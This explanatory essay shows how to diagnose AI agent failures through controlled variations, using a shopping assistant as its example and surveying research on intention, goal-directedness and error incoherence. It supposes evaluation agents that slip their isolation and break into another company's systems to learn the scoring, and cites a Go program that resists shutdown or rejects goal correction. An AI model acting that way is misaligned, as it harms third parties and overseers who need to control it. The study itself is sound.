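A host asks an AI shopping assistant to order the ingredients for a soup with no animal in it, and it orders fish stock. Perhaps it didn't know what the stock contained, or knew but didn't count fish as animals. It may have ruled out fish stock while planning the order and then bought it anyway. Or it may have just been looking for the cheapest stock. All four explanations predict the same order, so the host can't tell which is right from this failure alone. She can learn more by changing one thing about the task and letting the assistant shop again.

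If the assistant ignored its own plan, it seems to be means-ends incoherent, like the irresolute host. But calling it incoherent assumes that it has beliefs and intentions that ought to fit together, which many people doubt.

### Can a language model be irrational?

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but the requirements of rationality don't apply to a toaster. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls things that these requirements don't apply to "arational". It argues that some language models are arational and others aren't, depending on how developers trained them.

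They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states can represent the world, but they deny that this is enough for belief. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. If developers have trained a model only to predict text, the function of its internal states is to predict text. The model might build a picture of the world to help with this, but if a simpler, false picture led to better predictions, that picture would be working as it should. None of the model's states is therefore defective just because it is false, so none is a belief.

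Developers usually train such a model further, for example by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it to earn higher ratings. Hofweber and colleagues think that if the raters reward truthfulness, the model's states can acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs. Since contradictory beliefs can't all be true, a model with beliefs ought to avoid them. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that raters reward what they believe, which may be false. They note that philosophers raise a similar problem about whether perception connects people to the truth or only to how things appear.

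They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes something. Ask it whether *p* is true, and let *a* be the total probability it gives to answers that mean yes, and *d* the total for answers that mean no. Its degree of belief in *p* is then

*a* / (*a* + *d*)

If the host asks whether fish stock contains an animal, and the assistant gives "yes" answers a probability of 0.6 and "no" answers 0.2, its degree of belief that the stock contains an animal is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the same method gives 0.45 for "fish stock contains no animal", the two degrees of belief add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Lowering each by 0.1 would bring them closer to the truth overall, as measured by squared error, whichever statement is true. According to Hofweber and colleagues, this is why a model that aims at truth should have coherent degrees of belief.

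A model that breaks this rule isn't necessarily irrational. It learned from text in which people contradict one another, so it may contradict itself because it learned that text well. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, likewise suggest that language models can look irrational because people evaluate them by a different standard from the one used in training. The measure also relies on a model's answers, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

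Hofweber and colleagues leave intentions for later work, but one could extend their argument to cover them. If developers reward a system for completing tasks, some of its states may acquire the function of bringing about particular results, and those states would be defective when the results didn't follow. This is plausible for a system trained extensively on tasks. But a critic could say that the states only have the function of earning rewards, just as a text predictor's states only have the function of predicting text.

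The host needn't settle this before she investigates. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On his view, the host can justifiably say "the assistant doesn't count fish as animals" if that helps her predict what it will buy next week.

### Changing one thing at a time

The host could test each explanation by changing the information, the wording, the stakes or the task.

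| Possible explanation | What to change | Result that would support it | What else could cause that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant lacked a fact | Information: add "made from cod" to the shop's listing | It stops ordering the stock | The new words made it check the order more carefully |
| It misunderstood "animal" | Wording: ask for a soup with "no meat or fish" | It leaves out the fish stock, but buys it again when the request says "no animal" | It understood "animal" but guessed that the host eats fish |
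| It failed to act on its plan | Stakes: say that a mistake would spoil an important dinner | It now follows a plan that it had written before and ignored | The warning changed its plan or its goal |
| It had a different goal, such as spending little | Task: ask for fish soup when vegetable stock is cheapest | It orders vegetable stock | It confused the two products |

It makes sense to check the assistant's information first. If it can't tell what is in the tub, it may buy the wrong stock however well it understands the request. Once the listing names the cod, the host can rule out missing information before trying another explanation.

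She should also run each version many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If the assistant buys fish stock in six runs out of ten before she rewords the request and in five out of ten afterwards, she has learned very little. She shouldn't rely on asking it to define "animal", since an assistant with Potemkin understanding can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. She would learn more by having it shop for dishes that might contain gelatine, prawns or anchovies.

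More than one explanation may be true. An assistant that doesn't count fish as animals may also prefer cheap products, and fixing only one of these faults may not change what it orders. In that case, the person testing it has to change both together to see any effect.

### Which outcomes did the agent intend?

To test whether an artificial agent has a different goal, we need some idea of what it is for such an agent to have a goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

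In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

1. Guarantee that Bob gets the payment even if he leaves the garage alone. Leaving it alone is now worth 10, which is at least as good as 6, so he intended to get the payment.
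2. Guarantee instead that something destroys the car even if he leaves the garage alone. Leaving it alone is still worth 0, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

More generally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ another policy it could have followed, and *Y* a set of outcomes of π. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ with *Y* fixed as π would have made it)

and no smaller set would do. The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. A woman might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in particular circumstances. For example, a video service that shows addictive programmes may intend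 people to keep watching, but it doesn't intend this when someone has fallen asleep with the app on, because nothing it showed would have made a difference.

The formula uses the probabilities and causal connections in the agent's own model of its situation. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Like Oedipus, Louis models one person as two, in his case the pedestrian and his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

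An artificial agent's model is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions give the same answer if the agent always makes the best choice after any such intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

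Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the right. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what the agent did. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, would have looked the same as the first on the original levels, but it stopped running to the end of the level when someone put a coin in front of it.

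The behavioural test is harder to interpret when the agent is a language model. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English, it complied. When they then named the explosive and added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, because it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed.

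Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 didn't connect the French instructions with the explosive until it saw the name, as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have made the connection all along, but the name led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. One could check the test by naming the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would be enough to explain the change. Asking it separately what the French text describes would help to choose between the explanations, but GPT-4 might recognise the explosive when asked and still overlook it when translating.

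The same difficulty affects the shopping assistant. The observer and the agent need to share a model of the situation, and a conceptual error can make their models differ. Suppose the host adds prawns to the soup so that it will contain an animal whatever the assistant buys. An assistant that doesn't count prawns as animals won't see that anything relevant has changed. So the host has to know something about how the assistant classifies ingredients before she can use the test to find out what it intends.

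### How strongly does the agent pursue its goal?

An agent may have a goal but do little to reach it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's idea and measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They allow for imperfect agents by considering every level of competence and using whichever gives the best predictions. The measure is

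the average of log *q*(choice) − log(1/*n*)

where *q* is the probability that the best such prediction gives to the choice the system actually makes, *n* is the number of options, and the logarithms are natural.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the average of log *q* is about −0.50. Guessing, with a probability of ½ for each direction, gives log ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its choices are just as predictable from where the cheese is.

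How goal-directed a system appears depends on which goal the observer measures it against. Suppose the shopping assistant makes many choices between a vegetable product and an animal product. The animal product is meat in 80% of the choices and fish in the other 20%, and the assistant always rejects the meat and always buys the fish. Measured against the goal of avoiding animals, it is right 80% of the time and scores 0.19, like the first mouse. Measured against the goal of avoiding meat, it scores higher, at 0.55, because that goal predicts every choice about meat and is neutral about fish. But an assistant that aimed to avoid animals and didn't count fish as animals would make the same choices. The score therefore can't distinguish a conceptual error from a different goal, and the host would still have to try rewording the request or correcting the assistant.

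MacDermott and colleagues point out other limits. If researchers measure a system against its own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score, because they can always invent a goal of doing exactly that. And a low score may mean only that the researchers didn't think to measure the outcome the system was pursuing.

The measure also doesn't separate weak motivation from weak ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go to the cheese only 80% of the time while trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow:

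(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and full use of the agent's abilities would produce one 18 centimetres high. If the agent builds a tower of 17 centimetres, it scores 2/3. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

In one of their tasks, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It didn't know how tall the blocks were, but it could measure them as often as it liked. Each measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so repeating it helped. To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues:

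1. gave it the separate task of finding the height of one block, and recorded its errors
2. simulated the tower task by adding errors of that size to the true heights
3. chose the two blocks that then looked tallest, and recorded how tall their tower really was.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others that involved dividing blocks between two towers. They ran each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

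In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Means-ends coherence doesn't require an agent to intend every step that would help, and the model wrote only that more measurements would probably be a good idea, not that it had to take them. Its case therefore differs from that of the irresolute host, who knows what she must do and doesn't intend to do it.

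Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even the encouraged model performed well below its estimated ability. To check whether long conversations caused the shortfall, they took the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length wasn't the whole explanation.

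A low score can still have other causes. A model may not work out how the subtasks fit together, which is a failure of planning rather than motivation. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks some needed prompting to realise that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short or finish quickly, in which case it is balancing the given goal against another. The scores are for models from early 2025, but the method would work for later ones.

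### Consistent and erratic errors

These measures combine the results of many attempts. How much the attempts differ from one another may also help to explain why an agent fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate a model's consistent errors from its erratic ones:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose a recipe needs 10 litres of stock. One assistant orders 8 litres every time. Another orders 8 litres half the time and 12 litres the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first assistant's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first assistant and 1 for the second.

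Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Across these tasks, erratic error made up a larger share of the models' total error on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the difference might come from difficulty alone. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that an attempt is going badly rather than the cause.

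As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both. The share of erratic error can rise even when consistent and erratic error both fall, as long as consistent error (bias) falls faster.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that they shift between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary one. According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, their measure of incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*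 argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion.

The first objection is sound, and the fourth host helps to show why. She would use fish stock every time, so all her error is bias, but she isn't pursuing the wrong goal. Someone who wanted fish soup would score the same. An assistant could also have the wrong goal and pursue it erratically. Erratic error isn't the same as means-ends incoherence either, since an agent might order a different stock each day while always intending the means it believes necessary that day. The measure is still useful for deciding what to try next. If the errors are consistent, the host should look for a missing fact, a misunderstood concept or another goal. If they are erratic, a second attempt or a check of the order may be enough.

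Averaging many attempts reduces erratic error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and combined them in groups of up to 32. The variance was roughly inversely proportional to group size, while the bias, or consistent error, stayed the same. But they point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again. They also chose tasks whose targets they considered well specified. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if developers have rewarded the wrong thing.

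### Müller and Cannon on means and goals

One might think that a really intelligent agent would notice that its goal was mistaken or badly understood. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon discuss a related point in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They examine an argument for the danger of AI that has two premises:

1. AI may become so much more intelligent than people that they lose control of it.
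2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon think the premises use "intelligence" in two senses. The second premise is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. But the first premise requires general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on their ends and change them. If so, the premises can't be combined. If both premises use the same sense, Müller and Cannon hold that at least one is false.

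They imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. On the view they criticise, the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent, but it couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They doubt that a system with such a gap would be generally intelligent.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, that the program need not have this gap. It could consider whether something matters more than Go, and even whether to adopt another goal. But it would judge the change by the goal it already has, and giving up Go would lead to fewer wins. So it could fully understand the suggestion and still reject it.

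Häggström's reply seems right about what such an agent could think. Müller and Cannon could answer that judging every goal by one's present goal isn't reflecting on it, but that would show only that the agent lacks general intelligence in their sense. To show that people could keep control of the agent, they would also have to show that outwitting people requires this kind of reflection. They accept that purely instrumental AI could do serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

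The dispute also matters for correcting conceptual errors. Suppose a host tells her assistant that fish are animals. If its goal is to avoid whatever people call animals, it has a reason to accept the correction, which helps it reach that goal. If its goal is to avoid whatever it has so far sorted as an animal, Häggström's argument suggests that it could understand her and still order the fish. An assistant with either goal would make the same mistake at first, but she could tell which goal it has by correcting it about cod and then seeing whether it orders prawns when no one is there to check the order.

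### A break-in during an evaluation

The same tests apply when an agent does more than anyone authorised. Suppose a developer tests the computer-security skills of 100 AI agents that are supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 60 of them go beyond their task and break into another company's systems. Their messages suggest that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

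That motive fits several explanations. An agent might not have known that the company's systems were off limits. It might have known the rule but taken "the test environment" to include anything connected with the scoring. It might have accepted that the systems were off limits and carried on anyway. Or it might have cared about its score and given no weight to the rule.

Researchers could try to separate these explanations by repeating the test in a closed simulation. They could first tell the agents exactly which systems were off limits, then reword the rule, and then vary how much depended on the score. Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a further test, giving the agents a full account of how the scoring works before they start. If the agents had broken in to learn this, they should no longer have a reason to. If they still broke in, they must have had some other reason or not have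 trusted the account.

The agents in the original break-in were exchanging messages, so one agent's misreading of the rules could have spread to dozens of others. The break-in therefore shouldn't be treated as 100 separate attempts, of which 60 went wrong. To find out how consistent the error was, researchers would have to run the whole test many times, keeping the agents apart in some runs and letting them communicate in others.
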